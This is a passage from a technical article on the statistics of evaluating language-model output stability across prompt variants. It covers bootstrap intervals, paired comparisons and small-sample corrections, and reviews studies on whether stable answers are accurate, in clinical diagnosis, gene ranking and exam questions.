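Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *LexiDet-OVD*, tested detectors, software that finds objects in photographs from a written name such as "bicycle" or "bike". They measured how much accuracy changed between equivalent names for 30 classes of object. To compute intervals, they resampled the 30 classes with replacement 10,000 times, keeping all the wordings and detectors for a class together. This is the algorithm above, with classes in place of cases.

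Thakur and Singhal also computed intervals for single classes by resampling the photographs. For stepladders, one detector's accuracy differed by 73.3 points between the best and worst wordings, with an interval of 36.4 to 100.0. Only five photographs contained a stepladder. The interval also does not account for how the class was selected. They list stepladders because the gap was among the largest, and the largest of 30 estimates is usually too high because it is partly the result of chance.

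Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, chose the resampling unit separately for each measure. They gave small open models the same 500 examples from each of five tests, under five prompt wordings, and used 1,000 resamples. One measure was the spread, the difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy across four of the wordings. For each resample, they drew 500 examples and recomputed all four accuracies and the spread. On a test of whether a film review is positive, the spread was 0.084 for Phi-4-mini (interval 0.050 to 0.120) and 0.500 for Mistral-7B (0.448 to 0.546).

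Resampling examples is right for this measure, but the spread is biased upward. Even if four wordings were equally good, chance would make one look best and another worst. With 500 examples and an accuracy of 90%, the average spread would be nearly 0.03 if the errors under each wording were independent, and somewhat less if the model tended to fail on the same examples. Qwen-2.5-3B's spread of 0.028 on the film reviews could therefore be mostly due to chance. The bootstrap doesn't remove this bias. As Hesterberg explains, a percentile interval contains the bias twice, once from the original data and once from the resampling. Because a spread can't be negative, an interval that excludes zero is not evidence that wording matters. The difference between Phi-4-mini and Mistral-7B is far too large for this bias to explain.

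Another of their intervals has the dependence problem. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared two ways of calculating how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and found an average difference of 0.149 (0.118 to 0.184). They resampled 125 combinations of model, test and wording, but these came from only five models and five tests, so the interval is probably too narrow as a guide to what other models would show.

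### What the interval covers

Resampling cases estimates how much the mean would change with other cases of the same kind. Miller explicitly treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger population. If an evaluator picks ten textbook patients by hand, more resampling will not make the interval valid for a hospital's real patients. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) points out that a study needs no interval if it has scored the whole population of interest. A hospital that only wants to describe last year's chest-pain records, and has tested all of them, can report the mean alone.

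Whether the interval also covers new wordings depends on how the evaluator chose the variants. If every case uses the same ten templates, an unusual template shifts every case's score and stays in every resample, so the interval doesn't reflect how the result would change with different templates. If the evaluator instead draws fresh variants at random for each case, an unusual draw affects only that case. The differences between case scores then include variation from the draws, so the interval covers new wordings of the same kind. It also covers run-to-run variation because every case has its own reruns.

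*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) applies both choices to one set of results, and the resulting intervals are not interchangeable. One analysis uses the subjects in a test as the units and keeps the prompts fixed, so its conclusions extend to new subjects. Another uses 100 prompt variants as the units, so its conclusions extend to new prompts.

*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, separates three sources of variation. It resamples its 225 short scenarios to get intervals, reports run-to-run variation as agreement rates, and states that it did not test reworded prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) lists two more sources that its intervals leave out: differences between training runs and errors by the model that judges the answers. In a stability test, the extractor corresponds to this judge. If the evaluator extracts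 each item set only once, a quirk of the extractor affects every case and the interval doesn't reflect it.

An interval for one model doesn't apply to the next version of that model. An interval that covers new models would require resampling across models, and few tests include enough models to do that.

### The trap in resampling variants

For overlap scores, evaluators cannot make the interval cover new wordings by resampling variants the way they resample cases. When a draw includes the same variant twice, the program compares that variant's output with itself and records an overlap of 1.

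With *k* variants, any two draws pick the same variant with a probability of 1/*k*. If the true mean pairwise overlap is *m*, the average in the resamples is therefore

*m* + (1 − *m*)/*k*

For ten variants with an overlap of 0.50, the expected bootstrap mean is 0.55. For the three chest-pain lists used earlier, it rises from 0.45 to 0.64. More cases make the problem worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. With 400 cases and ten variants each, the interval could run from 0.53 to 0.57 and exclude the observed mean of 0.50.

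Hesterberg's general test for this fault is to duplicate every observation and see whether the statistic changes. An ordinary average doesn't change, but the mean pairwise overlap of the three lists rises from 0.45 to 0.56 because each list is now also paired with an identical copy. Hesterberg's own example is the sample variance, which is half the squared difference between two observations, averaged over all pairs. When a bootstrap sample includes the same observation twice, the difference for that pair is zero, so with ten observations the bootstrapped variance is on average about a tenth too low.

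Biologists have the same difficulty when they measure differences between individual animals or plants. *Approaches to biological species delimitation based on genetic and spatial dissimilarity* (2024) reports that earlier researchers discouraged the bootstrap for this reason, although nobody had systematically studied how well it performs on such data. *CLARITY* (2020) says the bootstrap is not straightforwardly valid for tables of similarities.

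There are several ways around the problem:

- **Keep the variants fixed.** Resample only the cases, and state that the result applies to these wordings. This is the simplest option, and if each case has its own random variants it costs nothing.
- **Leave out self-comparisons.** Count how often each variant came up, *w*, and average only over pairs of different variants, giving each pair a weight of *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ. If A comes up twice, B once and C not at all, the only pair is A and B.
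- **Use reruns.** When a variant comes up twice, compare two different reruns of it. If reruns overlap at 0.62 and variants at 0.58, ten variants raise the average by only 0.004, compared with 0.042 for comparing an output with itself.
- **Draw half the variants without replacement.** No variant can then come up twice. For a simple average, the standard deviation across random halves equals the standard error for the full set, and for a mean pairwise overlap it should be close.

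Leaving out self-comparisons takes little computing time because a resample of individuals creates no new pairs, as *The Symmetric Pair Matching Design* (2026) explains for a medical study method. The evaluator can compute every overlap once and change only the weights for each resample. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) examines this approach for systems that decide whether two records belong to the same person, and finds that it tends to overestimate the variance. This makes the intervals somewhat too wide, which is safer than making them too narrow.

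The method becomes unreliable with very few variants. With three variants, a resample has a one-in-nine chance of drawing the same variant three times, which leaves no pair of different variants to average. *Beyond Detection* (2026) omits resamples in which a measure's denominator is zero, and reports the result as undefined if no resamples remain. That is better than entering a zero, but three wordings still give little information about the range of wordings users might choose.

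With so few variants, leaving each one out in turn is more informative. Without A, the mean overlap of the three lists is 0.60. Without B it is 0.33, and without C it is 0.43. Thakur and Singhal did this for their accuracy gaps. With four wordings per class, dropping the most influential one from each class shrank one detector's average gap from 29.9 points to about 15, which shows readers that about half the gap came from one wording per class.

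### Comparing two models

To compare two models on the same cases, the evaluator should subtract one score from the other for each case and then resample the differences. Here is a second model, Y, alongside the ten scores from before:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
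| Model Y | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Model Y's mean is 0.05 higher. Resampling the two rows of scores separately gives an interval for the difference of about −0.13 to 0.22, which suggests that the test can't distinguish the models. Resampling the per-patient differences gives an interval of 0.005 to 0.095. This paired interval is much narrower because both models tend to score low on the same patients, and subtraction removes that shared variation.

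The benefit depends on how closely the two models' scores are correlated. If the scores of both models vary equally, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by one minus the correlation. The correlation in this example is unusually high, at 0.94. A correlation of 0.5 would halve the variance. (Miller gives a reduction of one third for that case, but the formula in the same paper gives one half.)

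Thakur and Singhal's results show why each measure needs its own paired interval. On one set of photographs, the detector OWLv2 was on average 3.46 points more accurate than Grounding DINO (interval 1.22 to 5.74), and its accuracy gap between the best and worst wordings was 18.07 points smaller (14.46 to 21.84). OWLv2's average accuracy also differed clearly from that of a third detector, YOLO-World-v2, but the interval for the difference in their gaps included zero. The evidence therefore supports ranking OWLv2 and YOLO-World-v2 by accuracy but not by stability.

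The prompt effect is also a paired difference, so the evaluator should compute it for each case and resample the cases, which keeps each patient's baseline with that patient's other scores. This gives the interval to compare with an equivalence margin.

### Small tests and scores near 0 or 1

The percentile interval is too narrow when there are few cases. Small samples tend to contain less variety than the population they come from, and the method makes no allowance for not knowing how varied the population is. Hesterberg calculated the size of the error for scores that follow a bell curve, along with a correction:

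| Number of cases | Chance of missing the true mean at each end (target 2.5%) | Percentiles that correct this |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.7% | 0.10 and 99.90 |
| 10 | 4.8% | 0.86 and 99.14 |
| 20 | 3.6% | 1.59 and 98.41 |
| 40 | 3.0% | 2.03 and 97.97 |
| 80 | 2.8% | 2.26 and 97.74 |

With ten cases, a nominal 95% interval is closer to a 90% interval. Correcting the percentiles, which gives what Hesterberg calls the expanded percentile interval, widens model X's interval from 0.38–0.63 to about 0.36–0.66. It also lowers the bottom of the interval for the difference between X and Y to about zero, so model Y's apparent advantage becomes doubtful.

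A bias-corrected interval shifts both percentiles when the share of resampled averages below the observed average isn't one half. The most common version, called BCa, also adjusts for skewed scores. For model X it gives about 0.39 to 0.65, slightly higher at both ends than the plain percentile interval, because the score of 0.95 skews the data. It does not correct for the small number of cases. It also doesn't reliably correct for self-comparisons, because if every resampled average is above the observed one, the share below is zero and the correction has no finite value.

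For a mean overlap across a hundred or more cases, these methods usually agree closely, and the plain percentile interval is the easiest to explain. With a few dozen cases or fewer, the expanded percentile interval is better. Strongly skewed scores require either more cases or Hesterberg's preferred method, the bootstrap *t*, which recalculates the standard error as well as the mean in every resample.

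Scores at the edge of the scale cause a more obvious failure. Suppose an evaluator asks whether pulmonary embolism stays on the list under every wording, and it does for all ten patients. Every resample then averages 1, so the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00, even though a sample of ten patients leaves some uncertainty. The standard-error formula fails in the same way. If embolism stays on the list for nine of the ten, the bootstrap gives 0.70 to 1.00 and the formula gives an impossible upper end above 1.

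Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, using simulated yes-or-no scores with a known true rate. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. The bootstrap's intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by assuming every rate is equally likely. For ten successes out of ten, both intervals run from about 0.72 to 1.00. For nine out of ten, the Wilson interval is 0.60 to 0.98.

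The main simulations gave the Bayesian method an advantage because they drew the true rates from the same distribution that the method assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution, the Bayesian method still generally did at least as well as the usual formula. They disagree with Miller mostly about smaller tests, since both sides accept the formula for tests with thousands of questions. Many clinical tests have fewer than a hundred cases, so their warning matters more there.

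Their simple methods require yes-or-no scores, while a Jaccard ratio can take values in between. An evaluator whose overlaps are nearly all 1 can instead count the cases with perfect overlap and report a Wilson interval for their share. The count needs one yes-or-no result per case, because counting all 45 pairs would bring back the false precision.

### What to report

The mean and its interval describe the average patient. The interval narrows as more patients are added to the test, but the differences between patients don't shrink. For model X, only five of the ten scores fall between 0.38 and 0.63, and the lowest is 0.20. A report should also give the spread across patients, such as the standard deviation (0.22 here) and the average of the lowest fifth of scores (0.25). It can include the lowest score, but without a bootstrapped interval, because no resample can contain a score below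 it.

A report needs to describe its rules for reading the outputs in as much detail as its statistics. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that their program marked an answer correct only if the text, or its last line, began with the right letter. When a prompt asked for reasoning first, five models scored between 9.8 and 19.8% on a science test. Under another rule, the same outputs scored between 47.2 and 71.2%. Resampling could not have revealed this problem, since every resample used the same faulty rule. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend publishing the rule and keeping the full text of every output so others can rescore it.

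They also recommend reporting failed extractions separately for each wording. On the film reviews, their program extracted a confidence figure from 0.2% of Mistral-7B's responses under one wording and from at least 94% under three others. Averaging across the wordings would have made this look like a moderate problem with the model.

For a stability test on lists of diagnoses, a complete report could contain these entries:

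| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Cases | Ten emergency records, a random sample of one hospital's chest-pain patients |
| Variants | Three paraphrases per record, a random choice from a larger set that a clinician had approved; full text in an appendix |
| Reruns | Three per variant in random order, with the model version, settings and dates |
| Extraction rules | The extraction prompt, synonym table and level of detail; the overlap between two extractions of the same output; failures for each variant |
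| Ratio | Jaccard, averaged over pairs of outputs from different variants, then over cases |
| Empty sets | Pairs with two empty lists left out of the mean, with their number; refusals counted separately |
| Run-to-run baseline | Mean overlap between reruns of the same variant, and the prompt effect with a paired interval |
| Resampling unit | The case, with all its variants and reruns |
| Resamples and interval | 10,000 resamples; expanded percentile interval |
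| Mean overlap | 0.50 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.66) |
| Spread across cases | 0.20 to 0.95, standard deviation 0.22, with every case score in an appendix |

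## Whether stable outputs are accurate outputs

A model that gives the same wrong list under every wording of a prompt has a perfect overlap ratio of 1. Researchers learn how often stable outputs are wrong by measuring stability on tasks that have a reference answer.

If only one exact set is correct, low overlap is a sign of error, because two very different lists can't both match that set. For lists A and B and a reference set R,

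J(A, R) + J(B, R) ≤ 1 + J(A, B)

The rule holds because one minus the Jaccard ratio behaves like a distance, so the distance from A to B can't exceed the distance from A to the reference set R plus the distance from R to B. Lists A and B in the earlier chest-pain example overlap at 0.43, so their average agreement with any single reference set is at most 0.71. For two lists with nothing in common, the average is at most 0.50. High overlap doesn't limit agreement in this way, since two identical lists can agree with the reference to any degree from 0 to 1.

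When several answers are acceptable, low overlap does not imply error. If ten diagnoses would all be reasonable for a patient, two lists of five can have nothing in common and contain no mistakes. Results from exam questions, which have one right answer, therefore tend to overstate how strongly instability indicates errors in open lists.

On questions with one right answer, high accuracy guarantees some stability. A model that answers 87% of questions correctly under each of two wordings must give the same correct answer to at least 74% of them. At 55% accuracy, the minimum is only 10%. Partly for this reason, comparisons between strong and weak models will tend to show accuracy and stability rising together.

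### Stable lists of genes

In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table comparing gene activity in lung tumours and the lymph nodes that drain them. The table listed each gene's effect size (the size of the difference) and adjusted p-value, which is lower when the evidence for a difference is stronger. One prompt asked for the 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes. Each model answered ten times at a temperature of 0, and Riasat compared the lists with a reference from DESeq2, the statistical program that produced the table.

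| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between reruns | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agreement with the reference list | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Overlap between two similar prompts | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Invented gene names per run, in a separate ranking task | 0 | 0 | 20 |

All three models were perfectly stable, but their agreement with the reference ranged from none to complete. The clearest failure was in the separate task, where Claude returned 20 names per run that were not in the table, and these invented names recurred from run to run. The same thing could happen if the table did not reach the model intact, but the stability score would be just as misleading.

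ChatGPT's low agreement is harder to judge. A ratio of 0.14 between two lists of 20 genes means they share five. The reference ranking used p-value alone, while the prompt specified both p-value and effect size, so ChatGPT may have followed the instructions and still scored 0.14. Gemini matched the reference exactly, so it appears to have ignored effect size.

The two "similar" prompts also contained different instructions. One was to balance effect size and p-value, and the other was to rank mainly by effect size and use the p-value only to break ties. Riasat acknowledges that this difference may explain some of the change. Gemini's two lists shared three genes, about as many as two random lists of 20 from 127 would share (20 × 20 / 127 = 3.1). A model that ranked by p-value under the first prompt and by effect size under the second could easily produce that result. Gemini's overlap of 0.08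 may be appropriate variation, while Claude's 1.00 means its list stayed the same when the instructions changed.

Two other tasks used fixed cut-offs. No gene in the table met the strict cut-off, so the correct answer was an empty list. ChatGPT and Gemini scored 1.00 and Claude scored 0.00, presumably because it listed genes that did not qualify. The paper instead describes Claude as failing to recover the significant genes, though there were none. For the looser cut-off, 35 genes qualified, and ChatGPT scored 0.47, Gemini 0.28 and Claude 0.00. Gemini's overlap coefficient was 1.00, which suggests that it returned all 127 borderline genes, since 35/127 matches its score of 0.28.

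The study shows that a perfectly stable output can be completely wrong. It used only one table of data, so it can't establish how often this happens.

### Comparing models

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave seven models the admission records of 158 patients with rare blood diseases. Each model produced five lists of ten diagnoses for each record. A language model merged synonyms, and two physicians checked the result. The researchers counted a list as accurate if it contained the correct disease anywhere, and measured stability with the Jaccard ratio.

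| Model | Rank for accuracy | Rank for stability |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini Experimental 1206 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen-Max | 6 | 3 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 7 | 2 |

The most accurate model, o1-preview, included the correct disease in 70.3% of cases. Yu and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy often went with lower stability, with Claude as the exception. GPT-4o also fits this pattern poorly, because it was the least stable model (overlap 0.152) but only fifth in accuracy. The rank correlation between accuracy and overlap is −0.43. With seven models, it would have to reach about −0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study gives only weak evidence of a trade-off.

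A trade-off between stability and accuracy is plausible for this task, though. Only the correct disease counts toward accuracy, so the other nine diagnoses can change on every run without affecting it. A model that draws on a wider range of rare diseases has more chances to include the right one, but its lists will also vary more.

Small models show more clearly that stable answers can be wrong. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Large Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) asked five models 600 medical questions from three datasets, using five prompt styles such as formal, simplified and role-play. Consistency was the share of styles that produced the most common answer. Gemma 2, with two billion parameters, had the highest consistency on every dataset, at 0.85 to 0.89, but its accuracy was only 33.0 to 43.5%, the lowest of the four models trained to follow instructions.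 Llama 3.2 was less consistent, at 0.77 to 0.81, but answered 49.0 to 65.0% of questions correctly.

The published figures also imply a minimum number of consistent errors. On the questions from the United States licensing exam, Gemma gave the same answer in all five styles 63.5% of the time, but its most common answer was correct only 40.0% of the time. Gemma must therefore have given the same wrong answer in every style on at least 23.5% of the questions. Some of this stability could come from a preference for a particular option letter, which could be tested by shuffling the options. A model that always chose B would have a consistency of 1 and be right about a quarter of the time on four-option questions.

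Stability scores also can't show which models are more accurate when all the scores are close to the maximum. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions*, five models gave the same answer on 98.4 to 99.6% of repeated attempts, but their accuracy on questions about clinical examination ranged from 47.7 to 76.9%.

Other comparisons do find more stable models to be more accurate. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar asked models to list the rules, conditions and other parts of a prompt. Most of the prompts' parts carried explicit labels, which provided a reference answer. Across the seven models with both measurements, stability correlated with every measure of correctness:

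| Measure of correctness | Correlation, seven models | Correlation without gpt-oss:120b |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labelled parts found | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Share of all listed parts that were correct | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Share of parts listed as labelled that were correct | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| F1 score | 0.76 | 0.53 |

One model, gpt-oss:120b, was both the least stable and the least correct. Without it, none of the correlations is statistically significant, partly because even a correlation of 0.77 isn't significant with only six models. The result therefore doesn't show that there is no relationship. But the other models do rank differently on stability and correctness. For example, mistral-large-3 was slightly more stable than the smaller ministral-3 (0.80 against 0.77) but found fewer of the labelled parts (84% against 94%).

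*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) warns against relying on consistency, but its results show a stronger association between accuracy and stability. Six models answered 150 medical exam questions and three paraphrases of each. The share of paraphrases that left the answer unchanged rose from 0.49 for the least accurate model to 0.90 for the most accurate. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation is 0.99, or 0.97 without the weakest model. Some of that correlation is inevitable because each question has one right answer, so a model that answers correctly every time also gives the same answer every time.

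Very low stability is therefore a useful warning on tasks with a single answer. Among fairly stable models, the most stable is not reliably the most accurate. There is less evidence for open lists, and the one clinical study of this kind leans slightly the other way.

### Comparing answers from one model

A doctor using one model would instead ask whether an answer that stays the same when the question is reworded is more likely to be right. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested this with 800 finance questions, most from professional exams. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text, and made three variants for each type of change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the originals and the variants. A consistency score of 1 meant the answers to the original and its three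 variants all matched.

| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong. Yet 60% of the errors were in consistent answers, because about 90% of answers were consistent. Keeping only the consistent answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Reviewing only the inconsistent answers would be an efficient use of a reviewer's time, since they make up about a tenth of the answers and contain 40% of the errors, but it would miss the other 60%.

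More rewording would remove few of the remaining errors, because in 77.7% of the consistent errors the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Adding a second model also gives limited help. On the items both models answered, they shared 159 consistent errors, compared with about 45 if their mistakes had been independent. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that models converge on the same wrong answers, but difficult questions and mistakes in the answer key would also produce shared errors.

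Agreement between reruns is a weaker guide on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1, which graduate students had collected by running each question 50 times. The questions came from a graduate-level science test (GPQA Diamond) and a mathematics competition (AIME). The correlation between the share of runs that agreed and the correctness of the majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. The largest model was the most consistent on the science test, where at least 80% of its runs agreed in 77% of the results. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement results.

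Ding also shuffled the answer options and found that part of the agreement came from their position. A prompt variant that reorders the options can reveal this effect, which rerunning an unchanged prompt can't.

These GPT-4.1 models are old, but newer methods may not solve the problem. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched a model's reasoning mode on and off and changed nothing else. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. Agreement between runs is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right when the model reasons first.

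The clearest report of no relationship between stability and accuracy comes from medicine. In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4 on 518 exam questions, using five prompts that called for different styles of diagnostic reasoning and 100 runs of each. Stability across the prompts did not differ significantly between questions GPT-4 answered correctly and those it answered incorrectly. Stability across reruns also did not differ significantly for four of the five prompts. Under the fifth, which called for intuitive reasoning, the model's word choices were less uncertain on questions it answered correctly.

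Three features of the design could have hidden a relationship between stability and accuracy. The accuracy verdicts were on outputs from an earlier study, not on the 100 new runs. Shyr and colleagues measured stability with embeddings of whole responses, which can be very similar even if the diagnosis differs. To compare prompts, they first averaged each prompt's 100 embeddings, which smooths out variation among individual answers. A non-significant result from this design is poor evidence that stability and accuracy are unrelated. It would be more informative to compare extracted diagnoses and judge the accuracy of those same runs.

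Difficulty complicates all these comparisons, since easy questions produce answers that are both stable and correct. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested four models on multi-step tasks. Overall, models that repeated the same sequence of actions were more often correct. On hard tasks this reversed for three of the four, and 52 of the 61 consistent results were marked wrong. But the researchers defined a hard task as one that the models got right less than 40% of the time on average, so most results on these tasks had to be wrong. They also judged that in only about 70% of the 52 had a model truly committed to a wrong answer.

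### The same answer for different reasons

An output can be stable in one part and unstable in another. Bolla and colleagues ran each question ten times and asked for the three to five clinical concepts behind each answer. Depending on the model, 73 to 96% of runs gave the same answer, but the sets of cited concepts had a mean Jaccard ratio of only 0.03 to 0.14. For lists of five, a ratio of 0.14 means that two lists shared little more than one concept on average.

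Some of this difference probably comes from wording, because the models wrote the concepts as free phrases, such as "Congenital Dysmorphic Features", and the described method has no step for merging synonyms. Embeddings of the full explanations had an average similarity of 0.66 to 0.89, though that measure can overstate agreement by missing real differences. The true overlap in reasons is probably well above 0.14, but we can't tell from these measurements how far above.

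The researchers also tested whether the cited concepts affected the answers. When they removed each concept from the question and asked again, the answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. More consistent answers changed less often (a correlation of −0.47), and correct answers changed less often than incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues suggest that a model that repeats its answer may be relying on a stable shortcut.

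The experiment doesn't establish this. Several findings often point to the same diagnosis, so removing one can leave the answer unchanged even if the model used them all. Unstable answers may change even when nothing is removed. OpenBioLLM, the least consistent model, departed from its usual answer in 27% of ordinary reruns, and its answer changed after 28% of the removals. If the reruns and removals used the same settings, removing a concept changed the answer barely more often than rerunning did. Subtracting the rate of change in ordinary reruns would show how much of the negative correlation remains.

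The low overlap still matters if a doctor will read the explanation. In that case an evaluator should extract the supporting findings as a separate item set and report their overlap alongside the diagnoses' overlap.

### Optimising for stability

Improving a model's accuracy doesn't necessarily make it stable. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models and found that paraphrasing usually changed overall accuracy only modestly. But answers to individual questions switched between right and wrong, at rates above 23% in the worst cases, and the gains and losses largely cancelled out in the total.

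Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, also found that prompts with nearly the same accuracy for the same model could differ greatly in flip rate, the share of answers that change when the prompt is paraphrased. Larger models tended to be both more accurate and more stable.

They then built a program that improves prompts automatically:

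1. It measures a prompt's accuracy and its flip rate.
2. It collects examples the model got wrong or answered inconsistently.
3. A language model uses these examples to write new prompts.
4. The program keeps the best new prompt if it scores higher than the old one, and repeats the process.

One version scored prompts on accuracy alone. The other gave equal weight to accuracy and stability. The researchers compared the two versions on three tasks with three models. The tasks were deciding whether a patient's record supports an instruction, whether a response about the record is correct, and which type of multiple sclerosis a note describes. These are five of the nine results:

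| Task and model | Flip rate, accuracy only | Flip rate, both goals | Accuracy, accuracy only | Accuracy, both goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction supported, Llama-4 Maverick | 30.9% | 3.6% | 63.3% | 52.7% |
| Response correct, GPT-OSS-20B | 45.3% | 26.2% | 58.0% | 53.3% |
| Response correct, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.9% | 1.8% | 68.0% | 65.3% |
| Type of sclerosis, GPT-OSS-20B | 17.1% | 15.6% | 87.3% | 88.0% |
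| Type of sclerosis, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.3% | 8.2% | 83.3% | 84.0% |

Adding the stability goal lowered the flip rate in eight of the nine combinations, by 7.4 percentage points on average across all nine. It also lowered accuracy in seven, and the average loss was 3.7 points. Each run used only 50 examples, so one example changes a score by two points and the smallest differences mean little. The search and the final scoring also appear to have used the same examples, which would make both versions look better than they would on new records.

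In the first row, Llama-4 Maverick's flip rate fell almost to zero, but its accuracy on a yes-or-no question fell to 52.7%. The combined score is half the accuracy minus half the flip rate, so it rose from 0.16 to 0.25, and the program counted this as a clear improvement. If "yes" is the right answer for half the records, a prompt that made the model ignore the records and always answer "yes" would also score 0.25, with 50% accuracy and a flip rate of zero. Counting the "yes" and "no" answers would show whether the optimised prompt had pushed the model toward always answering "yes".

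A developer can avoid trading accuracy for stability by setting a minimum accuracy first and then choosing the most stable prompt that meets it. This may not be possible for open lists of diagnoses, because there may be no accuracy score. A program that optimises only overlap can choose prompts that produce stable but useless lists.

### How short or generic lists raise the score

Short lists can raise overlap by leaving out the uncertain entries. Suppose a model always names acute coronary syndrome and pulmonary embolism, then picks three more diagnoses at random from ten other reasonable ones. Pairs of such lists have a mean Jaccard ratio of 0.42. If the prompt asks for only two diagnoses, the ratio rises to 1.00. The model has no more information about the patient than before, and the doctor receives fewer possibilities to check.

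Generic lists have the same effect even at full length, as with the model described earlier that gives everyone with chest pain the same five diagnoses. Vague entries such as "heart problem" also raise the overlap, because they match more often than specific ones. Shyr and colleagues found that Llama 3.2-1B, a model with only one billion parameters, gave the most similar responses across prompts, and they suggest that it is more robust to changes of prompt. It may instead have given generic responses, which would produce the same result.

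A better formula for overlap would not fix this, because identical sets must still receive the highest score under the properties that Nogueira and colleagues set out and in *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024). Loose matching adds another problem. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) describes problems when several items in one set can match the same item in the other, and warns that an optimiser searches for the high values that result.

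Companion measures can expose these tactics. Suppose three models take the same test on 100 patients with chest pain:

| Measure | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between prompt variants | 0.65 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Average list length | 5.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Overlap between different patients | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Distinct diagnoses across all patients | 60 | 30 | 5 |

R scores best and P worst on the first row, but the list length shows that Q gives very short lists, and the last two rows show that R gives everyone the same list. Tsintsiper and colleagues used a related measure when they counted the distinct diagnoses across the repeats for each sex. A test with relevant changes to the case would also reveal R's problem.

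Another check compares each output with its input. The invented genes were easy to detect because they were missing from the table. For a task such as picking out the important findings in a record, a program or a clinician can check whether each finding is in the record without deciding which findings matter most. Checking diagnoses takes more judgement, because a record seldom names every reasonable possibility.

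None of these measures would catch a model that gives each patient a specific, stable and wrong list. To detect such errors, experts have to review some of the outputs, including ones with perfect overlap. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking a small labelled sample before relying on consistency in a new field, and reporting three figures from it: the error rate among consistent answers, the share of all errors that are consistent, and the share of consistent errors that are identical under every variant. If a final diagnosis is available, an evaluator can also report accuracy as a separate main result, as Xia did.

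Clinicians can check each sampled list for entries that don't belong and for dangerous omissions. A small sample can rule out a very high error rate but can't prove that the rate is low. If clinicians find a serious fault in six of 100 stable lists, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate runs from 2.8% to 12.5%.
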